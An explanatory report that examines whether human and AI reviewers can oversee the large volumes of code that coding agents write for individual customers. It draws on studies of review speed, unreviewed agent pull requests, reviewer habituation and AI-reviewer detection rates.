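# Overseeing software that AI agents write and adapt for each customer

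## What is per-customer software, and why are agents making it practical?

Per-customer software is a product whose code differs from one customer to the next. With most business software, all of a vendor's customers run the same program, adjust some settings, and get the same update at about the same time. AI systems that write code have made it much cheaper to produce a separate version for each customer, and some developers now expect vendors to offer one. A vendor that did so would be responsible for hundreds of programs that none of its staff had read in full.

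An imaginary vendor sells appointment software to 500 clinics. It keeps its code in a repository, which holds a program's files and the history of every change to them. When a clinic in Leeds asks for a different waiting-list rule, the vendor creates a fork, a copy of the repository that can change without affecting the original. The vendor gives the work to a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes, runs and repairs code over many steps with little or no human direction. The agent finds the files that control waiting lists, edits them and runs the automated tests, small programs that run parts of the product and check the results. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed code change that someone checks before merging it into the main code. In this check, called code review, another programmer traditionally reads the change, looks for mistakes, and approves it or sends it back. After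 approval, deployment puts the new version on the servers that the clinic uses. The clinic's program also relies on dependencies for tasks such as sending text messages or encrypting records. These are packages of code that other people publish and update on their own schedule.

Suppose every clinic asks for one change a week. The vendor then has 500 pull requests a week, or 26,000 a year. Reviewing them at fifteen minutes each would take 125 hours a week, which is full-time work for three people. The 500 customer copies make up most of the vendor's software estate, meaning all the programs and versions it runs or is responsible for. The shared core of the code stays identical in every copy, while the rest diverges a little further each week. If a security flaw turns up in the original program, the vendor must repair 500 copies, and in some of them an agent may already have rewritten the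 code around the flaw.

### Why vendors sold everyone the same program

A programmer could always have written the Leeds clinic's waiting-list rule by hand, but maintaining the clinic's separate copy of the program was expensive. Each time the vendor improved the original, someone had to merge the improvement into the clinic's copy, which means combining two sets of changes to the same files. Standard tools do this automatically unless both sets change the same lines. In that case, the tools report a conflict, and a programmer has to work out what each change was for. With 500 copies and one release a month, the vendor would face 6,000 merges a year. Each copy would also need its own testing and support staff who knew how it differed from the others.

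So vendors mostly refused, and gave customers ways to vary the product without touching its code. The simplest are settings. Julien Danjou describes more elaborate ones in *Every Customer Gets the Same Software. That's Ending*. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, stores descriptions of a customer's extra fields, forms and rules as metadata, which the shared program reads as it runs. ServiceNow gives each customer a separate running instance of the product. Shopify has themes, which change how a shop looks. Many other vendors use feature flags, which are switches inside the shared code that turn a function on for some customers and off for others. Danjou says all of these work by "putting your changes somewhere the vendor never has to merge".

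Plug-ins, small programs that attach to a larger one at points its makers have provided, follow the same logic. A post on the blog of exe.dev, the company behind a coding agent called Shelley, explains that a person needs weeks to digest the core code of a text editor like Vim, so nobody would learn it just to make line numbers appear by default. It made more sense to design each feature for many users at once, so that the work of building it benefited all of them. But then somebody has to guess in advance where users will want to attach things. The post's author wanted Shelley to condense every code change in the background as soon as it was made, so that a shorter version would be ready to read. An agent with access to Shelley's source code added this after a single prompt. The author thinks it would have been close to impossible through another editor's plug-in system, because the attachment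 points were in the wrong places.

Standard products have drawbacks too. In *The Five-Minute Fork*, Willems describes how a feature for one customer becomes clutter for another, until the product is so full of nested settings that companies employ people just to administer it. Small customers' requests also wait behind those of bigger ones. Before agents, vendors and customers put up with these problems because per-customer software was worse.

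### What custom code cost SAP's customers

Some enterprise software never followed the rule. The German company SAP makes enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which large organisations use to keep records of their accounts, orders and stock. Danjou guesses that two companies running SAP share about 80% of the system and differ completely in the rest, because no configuration could reconcile their approval procedures. SAP's customers and their consultants wrote much of the part that differs, over decades.

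Customisation makes upgrades slower and more expensive. SAP wants its customers to move from its older systems to a newer one, S/4HANA. MyBusinessFuture gives the example of a mid-sized manufacturer whose system, customised over 15 years, has hundreds of custom functions, home-made reports and deeply embedded links to other programs. The company has to decide whether to retire or migrate each of these. The same article cites a study by the consultancy Horváth of 200 SAP user companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, in which 44% named decades of customisation and system maintenance as a hurdle. ITdaily's *Half of SAP customers will miss the 2027 migration deadline*, based on a survey of 198 respondents by the German-speaking SAP user group, also attributes much of the time and expense to customisation.

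How large a share of the trouble comes from custom code is harder to say. SAPinsider, a publication for SAP's users, calls adapting and repairing it the largest deployment hurdle. In the Horváth study, though, changes to business processes came out ahead of it, at 49%. Holland (2026), in *SAP ERP Migration and Transformation 2026*, drew on 296 members of SAPinsider's community, so these are all modest samples of people describing their own projects, and they give rankings of hurdles where a price would be more useful. Planning is patchy as well: according to ASUG's *Streamline SAP S/4HANA Migrations by Overcoming Custom Code Challenges* (2025), only 38% of organisations have a detailed strategy for migrating their custom code. (ASUG, a users' group, worked on that research with smartShift, a company that sells help with such migrations.)

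AI may reduce the cost of custom code. Hackmann (2026) writes in *Custom code* that new AI-based approaches could make possible a "clean core", SAP's term for a standard system free of customers' modifications. That would mean less per-customer software, but a company could also use the same agents to keep writing more custom code.

### Danjou's bet

Danjou expects per-customer software to become more common. Danjou argues that vendors refused to build it because they could not afford to maintain the separate versions, though they came to treat "we don't do custom" as a moral principle, seeing bespoke work as undisciplined and the customers who asked for it as a nuisance. If the cost of maintaining those versions collapses, the reason for refusing disappears.

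The essay responds to an argument that Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, made on his blog, antirez. He suggested that a code repository might now be more useful as a template than as a finished product, since users can have agents adapt it to their own hardware and problems. His example was his project DwarfStar, which runs AI models on a user's own machine. A model added support for a newly released AI system in about two hours, helped by the examples already in the code. Similar additions had previously needed a lot of steering from him.

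Danjou accepts the mechanism but doubts that open-source users want to own the result. Anyone who changes a template must then maintain the changes alone, and most companies that fork a database find after eighteen months that they have "accidentally hired a database team". Agents are good at regenerating what Danjou calls the leaves, such as a small component for reading monitoring data that an agent wrote for Mergify, the software company where Danjou works. Mergify never offered the component to the original project, because generalising it and arguing for it would have been more work than it was worth. Nobody trusts their data to a storage engine made this way. Danjou therefore thinks the template that matters is a vendor's own product, with the vendor responsible for each variation.

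Per-customer software then depends on the prediction that the agent that wrote a customer's variation can also carry it forward, fitting it to each new release and reporting what broke. Danjou had earlier listed maintenance among the costs that AI had not reduced, but now narrows that claim, saying that carrying a divergence forward has become easier even though maintenance in general has not. If the prediction is right, the penalty that SAP's customers face disappears, but if it is wrong, Danjou says, the whole idea is a trap. Danjou believes it is right, but adds that Mergify does not do this for its customers, that it probably isn't ready, and that the tools may not be either. Mergify's closest equivalent is internal. Each engineer has built a separate program for directing agents, because that was easier than agreeing on a common one.

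Exe.dev recommends a nightly job in which an agent fetches the original project's latest changes, reapplies the user's own on top, checks that the program works and replaces the old version. This is nearly what Danjou describes, but for a single user. OpenHands' *Coding Agents and Technical Debt* warns that updating a customised fork after a year can take a team weeks, and that the work has to be repeated at the next update. OpenHands has a product to sell to people who would otherwise maintain such a fork. Its warning is compatible with exe.dev's advice, since a nightly update involves one day's changes and a yearly one involves hundreds of days' worth. This doesn't settle whether nightly updates would work for 500 copies at once.

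Per-customer software has always had other problems besides merging, and making code easier to write doesn't solve them. Danjou mentions that support gets harder when "click the button in the top right" no longer means the same thing to every customer, that the manual's screenshots stop matching, and that experience with the product at a previous job stops being an advantage.

### Customers who fork the product themselves

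Who could check the changed copy depends heavily on who keeps it. The vendor may keep it, as with the 500 clinics, or the customer may take the vendor's code, change it and keep the result. A firm may also stop buying a tool and have agents write one from scratch for its own use.

Customers' own forks are well documented, at least among programmers. Willems used Excalidraw, an open-source drawing program that runs in a web browser, and wanted to keep several drawings open in tabs. The free version lacks this feature, and its makers have a commercial reason to leave it out, since managing several drawings is part of what they charge for. Willems asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add tabs. Codex needed one correction to the layout, and the whole job took five minutes. Willems could have made the change by hand but would probably never have got round to it. The example shows that starting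 a fork now takes very little work, but not how much work the fork will need in two years, when Excalidraw itself has changed.

In *The age of personalized software*, Saffron describes a similar case, using agents to improve the window that a Linux desktop shows when someone shares their screen. The request had been open since 2022, and the work would once have taken an engineer about a week. With agents it took about an hour, including a crash that the models introduced and then helped to fix. Saffron is not an expert in the programming language involved and kept the result private, because it seemed unfair to ask the project's one main maintainer to spend hours checking machine-written code for security problems. So a fork can work well for its owner without anyone competent having reviewed it. Exe.dev argues that for single-user software, checking whether it seems to work can often replace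 careful review. That may be reasonable for a screen-sharing window, but it is much less so for software that handles a clinic's patient records.

NanoClaw, a small open-source AI assistant, has made forking the normal way to use it. It comes without connections to Gmail, WhatsApp or other services. Cohen (2026), in *NanoClaw has no features (and that's a good thing)*, explains that users add these through "skills", written instructions with sample code that Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) follows to modify the user's own copy. Each user ends up with a different program. Cohen argues that this makes oversight easier, because a person can read a few thousand lines of code they chose to add, but not the 400,000 lines of a large assistant. This is a fair point about one copy with one owner, but it weakens as the number of copies grows. The project has also run into the old problem of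 merging updates into customised copies, which "produces painful conflicts" according to skills.sh's *migrate-nanoclaw*, a NanoClaw upgrade tool. The project first told users to edit the code, but has since moved some way back towards plug-ins. It now advises users to keep their changes separate from the core code so that updates don't conflict with them.

### Firms that write their own tools

Businesses that don't sell software are also replacing programs they bought with ones that agents build. The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* describes Greenleaf Management, an Atlanta property manager with about 55 employees, which replaced Salesforce with an application it made using Replit and Claude Code. Greenleaf saves around $100,000 a year and spends about $300 a month on upkeep. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps*, which summarizes the same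 reporting, reports that five companies of 20 to 70 people left Salesforce or its competitor HubSpot within six months and cut their software costs by 40% to 80%. One of them, Atonom, replaced a $40,000 contract with an application that it expects to cost $1,200 a year.

*美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, a Chinese account of the story by 李, adds details that help in judging the savings. Greenleaf had been paying a full-time employee and an outside consultant to look after its Salesforce account, so switching also freed it from the administrative burden that Willems describes. The Seattle Seawolves, a rugby club, saved about $100,000 by replacing Salesforce and a ticketing system, but the work took four engineers four months. If they did nothing else in that time, their pay probably exceeded the first year's saving. The firms' own managers gave all of these figures within months of switching,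 and Atonom's $1,200 is a projection.

Surveys suggest that the practice is widespread, though they define it loosely and often come from companies with a stake in the answer.

| Source | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| McKeon, in *The build vs. buy shift* | 817 builders, including customers of Retool, which sells tools for building such software (late 2025) | 35% had replaced at least one bought tool with a custom one |
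| Constantin (2026), in *Shadow AI found in 35% of small businesses using AI* | 1,150 business leaders in four countries, for Pax8, a marketplace for AI and cloud software | 67% of firms that use AI had built at least one AI solution now in regular use |
| CIO Dive, on a McKinsey survey | More than 1,700 employees (May to June 2026) | Nearly a third had decided against buying at least one software feature because they could build it |

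PYMNTS reports the Retool figure as "35% of enterprises", which is too strong because Retool surveyed individual builders, including its own customers. Pax8's 67% covers automated workflows and customised models as well as ordinary programs. McKinsey's sample is the broadest, with responses from 97 nations according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, but its finding is more about single features than whole products. Companies are also still buying software. PYMNTS notes that ServiceNow renewed 97% of its contracts in the first quarter of 2026 and that spending on enterprise software was on course to rise 15% over the year.

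These firms have no vendor responsible for the software they build, and often nobody whose job is to check it. In the Pax8 survey, the share of builders with a formal, documented review of what they had made ranged from 23% in Britain to 45% in Sweden. In Retool's survey, 60% had built something in the past year without their IT department's oversight.

### Vendors that keep a version for each customer

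The imaginary vendor with 500 clinics has the least evidence behind it. The closest real companies employ forward-deployed engineers. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) defines them as software engineers who alternate between a customer's team and the vendor's product team. Palantir, the data-analysis company, made the role famous, and until 2016 it had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers. Demand has since spread. *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026) counts more than 7,300 American job postings for the role in the first nine months of 2026.

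Palantir writes code for individual customers, and did so before coding agents existed. According to TBR's *Forward-deployed Engineers*, each engagement produces a custom platform that combines shared microservices (small programs that each do one job and pass data to one another) with newly written ones. On that description, the custom parts are separate programs from the shared ones, which is easier to maintain than hundreds of edited copies of the same files. Other vendors hand the work over to the customer. Amazon says its engineers deploy into the customer's own cloud account and train the customer's staff to run the system without them. At Salesforce, small teams work full-time for one client for about three months.

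That much labour makes sense only for large contracts. In *What happens when technology evolves faster than your sales process can adapt?*, the investor Tunguz puts the threshold at about $100,000 per contract, because a vendor can't profitably assign an engineer who costs $200,000 to a customer who pays $10,000. This puts a number on Danjou's point about budget. If an agent did most of the engineer's work, the threshold would fall, perhaps far enough to include a clinic. Willems expects vendors to respond by selling a starting point along with tools for changing it safely, such as permissions, audit logs, test generation and a way to undo a bad change. Vendors also have a motive to do this, because customers would find it harder to leave a product that had been adapted to them over years. All this is still a forecast, and Willems says that most companies aren't ready for the complexity.

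The best account from inside a vendor describes a company that tries to avoid per-customer software. Decagon sells AI agents that answer customer-service calls and emails, and it has both forward-deployed engineers and coding agents. *How Forward Deployed Engineering is done at Decagon* (Rekhi, 2026) describes the temptation when an important customer wants a feature at once and an engineer with Codex or Claude Code can quickly build it for that customer alone. Decagon's engineers try instead to find a version that later customers can use too, and put that into the shared product. For instance, they wrote about 25 custom connections to customers' record systems before building a way for customers and non-engineers to set up the connection themselves. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* credits Palantir's engineers with a similar habit of bringing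 customers' needs back into the common product.

Decagon is only one company, and Rekhi was describing it in a conference talk, so its practice may be less tidy than the description. Still, the example poses a problem for Danjou's argument, because Decagon avoids custom code even though writing it now takes the company little effort. Rekhi says a pile of prompts and patches is brittle for both the vendor and the customer, and only the person who made an exception understands it. Danjou could answer that agents will soon take on this burden too, but Decagon already has agents and has chosen not to rely on them for that.

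## How much agent-written code do people still read, and could they read it all?

The vendor with 500 clinics would need only a few reviewers if each clinic asked for one small change a week. But clinics that get a change within hours will probably ask for more, and agents will add changes that no clinic requested, such as repairs and dependency updates. Suppose each clinic's copy gets 10 changes a week of 150 lines each, for a total of 750,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading them would take 2,500 hours a week, or 125 people each reading for 20 hours.

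A team of three would have 60 hours, enough to read 18,000 lines, or every change to 12 of the 500 copies. To read every change to all 500, they would have to read 12,500 lines an hour, or more than 200 a minute.

### How fast people can read code

Of these assumptions, reading speed has the most research behind it, though it looks like the shakiest. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described the formal inspections that IBM used. Each member of a team of about four first studied the code alone. Then the team met, and one member talked through the logic while the others looked for errors. For systems software, such as parts of an operating system, people prepared at about 125 lines an hour and the meeting covered about 150 lines an hour. For a business application at the insurer Aetna, the rates were 709 and 539.

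Counting both stages, each person on the Aetna team got through about 306 lines an hour, and each person on a systems team about 68. So 300 is a fair estimate for one inspector of business software like the clinics'. A team of four working at Aetna's rates would need about 9,800 hours of staff time for the vendor's weekly output. (A line of 1970s code isn't quite the same unit as a line today, so the match is only rough.)

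Fagan also explains the limit of 20 hours a week. Inspectors found fewer errors after about two hours, so he advised sessions of no more than two hours and considered two a day acceptable, which makes 20 hours over five days.

Later research on individual reviewers suggests a slower pace. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had reviewed their own work. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews caught more than half of the defects but still missed many.

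An article in CM Crossroads allows slightly faster reviewing. It describes a study at Cisco that ended in 2006, in which 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines over ten months. Smart Bear, which sold the reviewing software that Cisco used, analyzed the results. The article recommends reviewing fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. According to the article, a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. It also sets an absolute maximum of 400 lines per review. The reviews in the study averaged 1,280 lines, so either a few were enormous or Cisco's developers often went over the limit. The vendor's agents would take just over four weeks to write as much code as Cisco's developers reviewed in those ten months.

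The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Hours of reading a week | People reading 20 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 125 |
| One change a week per copy, not 10 | 250 | 13 |
| 50 lines per change, not 150 | 833 | 42 |
| 200 lines an hour (Kemerer and Paulk) | 3,750 | 188 |
| 500 lines an hour (top of the range in CM Crossroads) | 1,500 | 75 |
| 1,000 lines an hour (probably not reading) | 750 | 38 |
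| Teams of four at Aetna's rates (Fagan) | 9,800 | 490 |

The estimate that three reviewers could handle one weekly change per clinic assumed that they read all day and spent fifteen minutes on each change. Reading a 150-line change in fifteen minutes means reading 600 lines an hour, which is too fast by any of these standards. Three reviewers could keep up only if several assumptions were more favourable to the vendor at the same time. If each copy had one 50-line change a week, and reviewers read 500 lines an hour, the reading would take 50 hours a week.

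The calculation treats every change as different. If an agent made the same edit in all 500 copies, a person might read it once, as long as something reliable confirmed that the other 499 edits were identical. On the other hand, the calculation counts only the changed lines, and a reviewer often has to know about code elsewhere in the program. Farrag (*Reviewing Beyond the Change*, 2026) examined 92,042 comments that reviewers left on agents' pull requests. At least 6.5% named something that already existed outside the change, such as a function the agent could have used. The method missed many such references, so the true share is probably higher. Reviewers of customer copies would also have to remember which functions exist in which copy.

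### How much people read on GitHub

Companies rarely publish their review records, so the evidence on what people read comes mostly from open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review changes to it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that agents had submitted. They came from the AIDev dataset and were limited to projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review. AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest, leaving only 16% of the total with a recorded review involving a person. People may have read some of the others, because silent approvals were counted as no review.

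Within the same projects, agents' changes get about as much human review as people's changes do. There, 71% of agents' pull requests had a review, against 65% of people's, and a person took part in about 30% of both. The overall figure of 61% without a review therefore comes largely from the other projects in the collection, where, by subtraction, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no review. Those projects may review very little, whoever writes the code.

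People reviewed agents' pull requests differently from human-written ones, though. Among reviewed pull requests, humans alone had reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human-written ones. About 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written work. The researchers classed nearly all the other comments as human review, including remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). A comment from a person is therefore weak evidence that the person read the code.

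More recent figures show people reviewing much more of what agents write. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the histories of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over 50% of the agents' merged changes had received no human review. By February 2026, this had fallen to about 12%. The share of human-written changes that received no human review stayed at about 14% throughout.

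Some projects still merged changes without review, and they seem to have chosen which ones by how risky they looked. Agents' changes to tests went unreviewed 69% of the time, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) 41%, and bug fixes 25%. Leaving tests unreviewed is a sensible way to save reviewers' time if a faulty test does little harm, but not if the project relies on those tests to catch mistakes in code that nobody reads.

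### Who counts as an independent reviewer?

A person who sets an agent to work and then checks the result could count as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that the choice reverses their result. In the average project, this person was the only human involved in 40% of the agents' merged changes. Somebody else took part in about 25%, and no human reviewed the remaining 35% or so. (That last figure is well above 12% because it gives every project equal weight and includes the early months.)

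About 65% of agents' changes had independent review if the agent counts as the author, because the person who started it then counts as an independent reader. If the agent counts only as a tool, the share in the same data drops to 25%. The share for human-written changes was 48%.

It seems safer for the clinic vendor to treat the agent as a tool. An employee who misunderstands what the clinic in Leeds wants will pass that misunderstanding on to the agent, and may then approve the code because it does what the employee asked.

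### Do reviewers become less careful?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the AIDev collection between January and July 2025. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Overall, 52% of the reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

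Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers approved code out of habit as their workload grew. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust agents would have approved more often but inspected just as closely, whereas these reviewers also commented less. This isn't fully convincing, because the number of comments depends on how many faults reviewers find as well as how closely they look. If agents' code had improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. The makers updated the agents during those months, and the study didn't measure code quality.

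Agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller, so easier reviews probably don't explain the change. A reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did, which is some evidence against better code as the cause. But experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. That would be true whether agents had improved or reviewers had merely come to trust them.

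Yu's finding and Agarwal's could both be correct, though Agarwal and colleagues describe them as opposites. The two studies measured different things at different times. Yu's team looked at how regular reviewers behave, and Agarwal's looked at whether anybody reviewed a change at all. A project could start reviewing every agent change while each reviewer looks less closely. Yu's data also end in July 2025, when a large share of agents' changes still went unreviewed.

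Duma's team used the same collection as Yu's, so the 61% probably describes the early period as well. It also covers unmerged changes. Agarwal's count of merged changes is more useful for judging risk, because an unread change does no damage if it never enters the program. The most recent evidence is fairly encouraging about whether people look at agents' code, but much less so about how closely they look or how independent they are. All of it comes from projects where reviewers deal with one codebase, which is easier than dealing with 500.

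### Queues and skimming

When a vendor has too few people to read all the changes, it can delay them, accept them unread, or read them faster. Delaying them can't work for long, because a vendor with 60 hours of reading time and 2,500 hours of new code to read each week would add 2,440 hours to its backlog every week.

The open-source records show signs of a queue. Among the reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed, the median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. The reviewers were also commenting less, so the changes were probably waiting in a backlog, although people may also have submitted them at different times of day. In Agarwal's sample, the median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, as people began reviewing more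 of them. Human-written changes took about eight hours by then.

Skimming is harder to see in the records, but practitioners often write about it. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help them analyse 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review. Many of the writers describe a cycle in which more code leads to quicker, shallower reading, and tiredness then makes reviewers less willing to review carefully. Reviewers are tempted to skim agents' code because it looks tidy. Reading it carefully also takes longer, because they have nobody to ask why it was written that way and must reconstruct a reason themselves.

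Shallow reviews could also make later ones worse. Reviewers who skim don't learn how the program works, so they are less able to judge the next change, and people who stop writing code may gradually lose the skill of reading it. The researchers offer all this as hypotheses based on opinions, some of them from firms that sell review tools. Nobody has yet tested most of the proposed links.

### Who does the extra work?

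Someone who submits agent-written code without explaining or testing it saves time but leaves that work to the reviewer. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) call this "reviewability debt". In a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% said the number of pull requests they had to review had increased since AI-written ones became common.

Many reviewers set conditions before they review AI-written code. Two-thirds of respondents said they wait until an AI-written change has passed automated checks before they look at it, and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Many said they put off or skip a review when the description is vague (65%) or when the change is very large and hasn't been split up (51%). Only 13% said they leave AI-written changes until last.

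Rahman and colleagues also asked how willing people were to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed the checks. For refactoring that was supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, 52% were likely to accept a change written by a person and 20% one written by an AI. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8% and 5%. The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation, so the gap may exaggerate the effect of authorship.

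These conditions suit open-source projects, where strangers submit code and a maintainer can refuse to look at it. The clinic vendor, however, submits changes to itself. It can tell its agents to keep changes small and describe them well, but if it sends a change back for lack of explanation, one of its own employees has to supply the explanation.

### Judging code that looks right

Reviewers say they are especially wary of code that looks correct but isn't. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a companion paper (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), compares how people judge AI-written and human-written changes. The two papers report the same number of respondents, with the same backgrounds, so they almost certainly draw on the same survey and aren't independent evidence.

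In this paper, 61% of respondents said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. The most common reason to feel sure enough about a person's change was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%), while for an AI's change it was that the reviewer could personally reason through all the critical cases (55%). If some part remained uncertain and there was no time to check it, 44% would block an AI's change and 19% would block a person's. About a fifth said they rewrite some of the AI's logic themselves to check it, roughly twice the share who do this for human-written code.

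Reviewers who did all this would read agents' code more slowly than 300 lines an hour, so the vendor would need more than 125 of them. But people say they review more strictly than GitHub records suggest. In Agarwal's sample, half of the agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 38% of human-written ones. People who volunteer for a survey about code review may also be unusually conscientious.

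In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. So reviewers may believe they are stricter with AI code without catching more of its mistakes.

A good explanation from the author may also be weaker evidence of sound code than it used to be. According to CM Crossroads, authors had added notes for the reviewers beforehand in about 15% of the reviews at Cisco, and these reviews turned up hardly any defects. The analysts examined 300 of them and concluded that the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, not that the notes had lulled the reviewers into agreeing. A coding agent can write fluent notes for every change whether or not it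 has rechecked the code, so when reviewers find few defects in code an agent has annotated, it is more plausible that the notes lulled them.

### What human review achieved before agents

Before agents, careful inspection could find most of the errors in a program. Two programmers wrote the 4,439-statement Aetna application that Fagan describes. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later testing found another 8, so inspection found 82% of them. No more turned up in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, including inspection meetings, against a forecast of 62. Fagan attributes the saving to fixing errors early, since late repairs could cost 10 to 100 times as much.

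The 82% figure comes from one small program, and Fagan was promoting the method, so it is better read as what a disciplined team can achieve than as a typical result. Such inspections were also much more thorough than the on-screen reviews that had replaced them for most programmers by the 2010s. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was still the main reason people gave for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected. The reviews also spread knowledge, kept the team aware of what others were doing, and produced alternative solutions.

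Other studies, summarized by Farrag, also showed that most of the problems reviewers found in industrial and student projects concerned how easy the code was to understand and change, and fewer affected what the program did. Reviewing still seems to have improved quality, since software with low review coverage had more defects after release. Reviewers' familiarity with the code also mattered. Their comments became more useful over their first year, and parts of a program tended to have more defects when their reviewers lacked expertise in them. These are correlations, and well-run teams may simply review more and program better.

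With 500 copies, the vendor would struggle to get the same benefits even if it could afford the readers. Someone who reads a change to the Leeds clinic's program learns about that program, but the lesson may not apply to the next copy, where an agent has rewritten the same files differently. A reviewer would have to stay with a small group of clinics to build a year's familiarity. Even if AI reviewers found enough defects for human review to end, as the software researcher Martin Monperrus proposes, the vendor's staff would still need another way to learn how the programs work.

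Review also established who was responsible for a change, because a named colleague had read and approved it. Rahman and colleagues quote a reviewer who now asks who will own a change after the merge, and doesn't consider it ready if "no human can explain or maintain it". The vendor could easily make an employee responsible for each copy, but with 500 copies and three reviewers, each reviewer would answer for about 167 programs and could read all the changes to only four of them.

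## How well do AI reviewers find defects?

If people can't read all the code that agents write, other agents might read it for them. An AI reviewer is a model or agent that reads a proposed change and reports defects. Duma and colleagues found that such reviewers already work without people on many open-source changes. The clinic vendor could have one review each of its 5,000 changes a week for much less than the pay of 125 human readers. It is less certain whether the reviewer would find the defects, and the answer changed a good deal during 2026.

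### From a change to a list of comments

The simplest AI reviewer calls a language model once. It sends the model the pull request's title, description and diff (the lines that the change adds and removes), and asks for any bugs. The model returns a list of comments, each with a file, a line, an explanation and a severity. Some reviewers then send the list back to the model and ask what it missed.

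Suppose an agent changes the Leeds clinic's waiting list so that urgent patients come first. A model that sees only the diff could notice that the new code sorts the list backwards, but not that code in another file still sends texts to patients in the old order. A reviewing agent with a copy of the repository could find that file by searching for other code that uses the list. If it is also allowed to run the program, it can add three invented patients to the list and see who gets the first text, instead of predicting what the code will do.

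AI reviewers rarely run code, even when they are allowed to. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded what ten models did while reviewing and found that they spent most of their steps reading and searching. Even Claude Opus 5, the best at finding bugs, ran code in only 9.7% of its steps.

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of known defects that it reports. A false alarm is a comment that reports a defect where there is none. A useful comment is one that a developer could act on, whether or not it concerns a known defect. A reviewer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a reviewer that made one sensible suggestion about each change but missed every known defect would have a detection rate of zero, even though all its comments were useful.

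### CR-Bench-v2 and the missing two-thirds

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested reviewers on real defects from open-source programs. They started from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from Python projects, each with the patch that fixed the bug. They used a language model to discard the cases that it classified as impossible for a reviewer to prevent. For the rest, they looked up which pull request had last changed the lines that the patch repaired. They kept a case only if they could trace it to a single pull request, which became the change to review.

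This left 584 of the 2,294 cases in SWE-bench. The main tests used a set of 174, drawn from 500 cases that people had checked. These 174 come from 11 projects, with 63 from the web framework Django. About 83% of the defects are errors in a program's logic or flow, and nearly all are of medium or high severity.

Pereira and colleagues tested a commercial product, Google's Gemini Code Assist, and four models, each with and without a round of self-criticism. Three other models judged whether any comment identified the known defect. The best reviewers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with self-criticism, found about 33% of the defects (58 of 174), but 46% and 49% of the high-severity ones. Self-criticism helped every model, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

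Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1% of the known defects, or about 14, although the judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A vendor that chose an AI reviewer by asking developers whether they liked its comments could easily end up with one that misses most defects.

The 33% figure is probably too low for a current reviewer. None of the eight systems the researchers built could open other files or run code, and better models have since appeared. Each case also has only one known defect, so a reviewer that reported a different real bug got credit for a useful comment but not for a detection.

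Some of the changes may not have contained the defect, because the pull request that last touched a faulty line may only have reorganised code that was already wrong. Yang, He and colleagues used a similar tracing method for part of their own test, then had a model check whether the traced lines had introduced the bug. That check and a related one on the type of change removed 432 of 1,168 pairs, or 37%. CR-Bench-v2 has no equivalent check, though its single-pull-request rule probably removes some of these errors. On the other hand, the models may have seen these public bugs and their fixes in training, which would make the scores too high.

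### Newer models find more

Yang, He and colleagues built a larger test, CRBugBench, from 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the other half were merged and reported later. The agents could search the whole repository but weren't told that a bug existed. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

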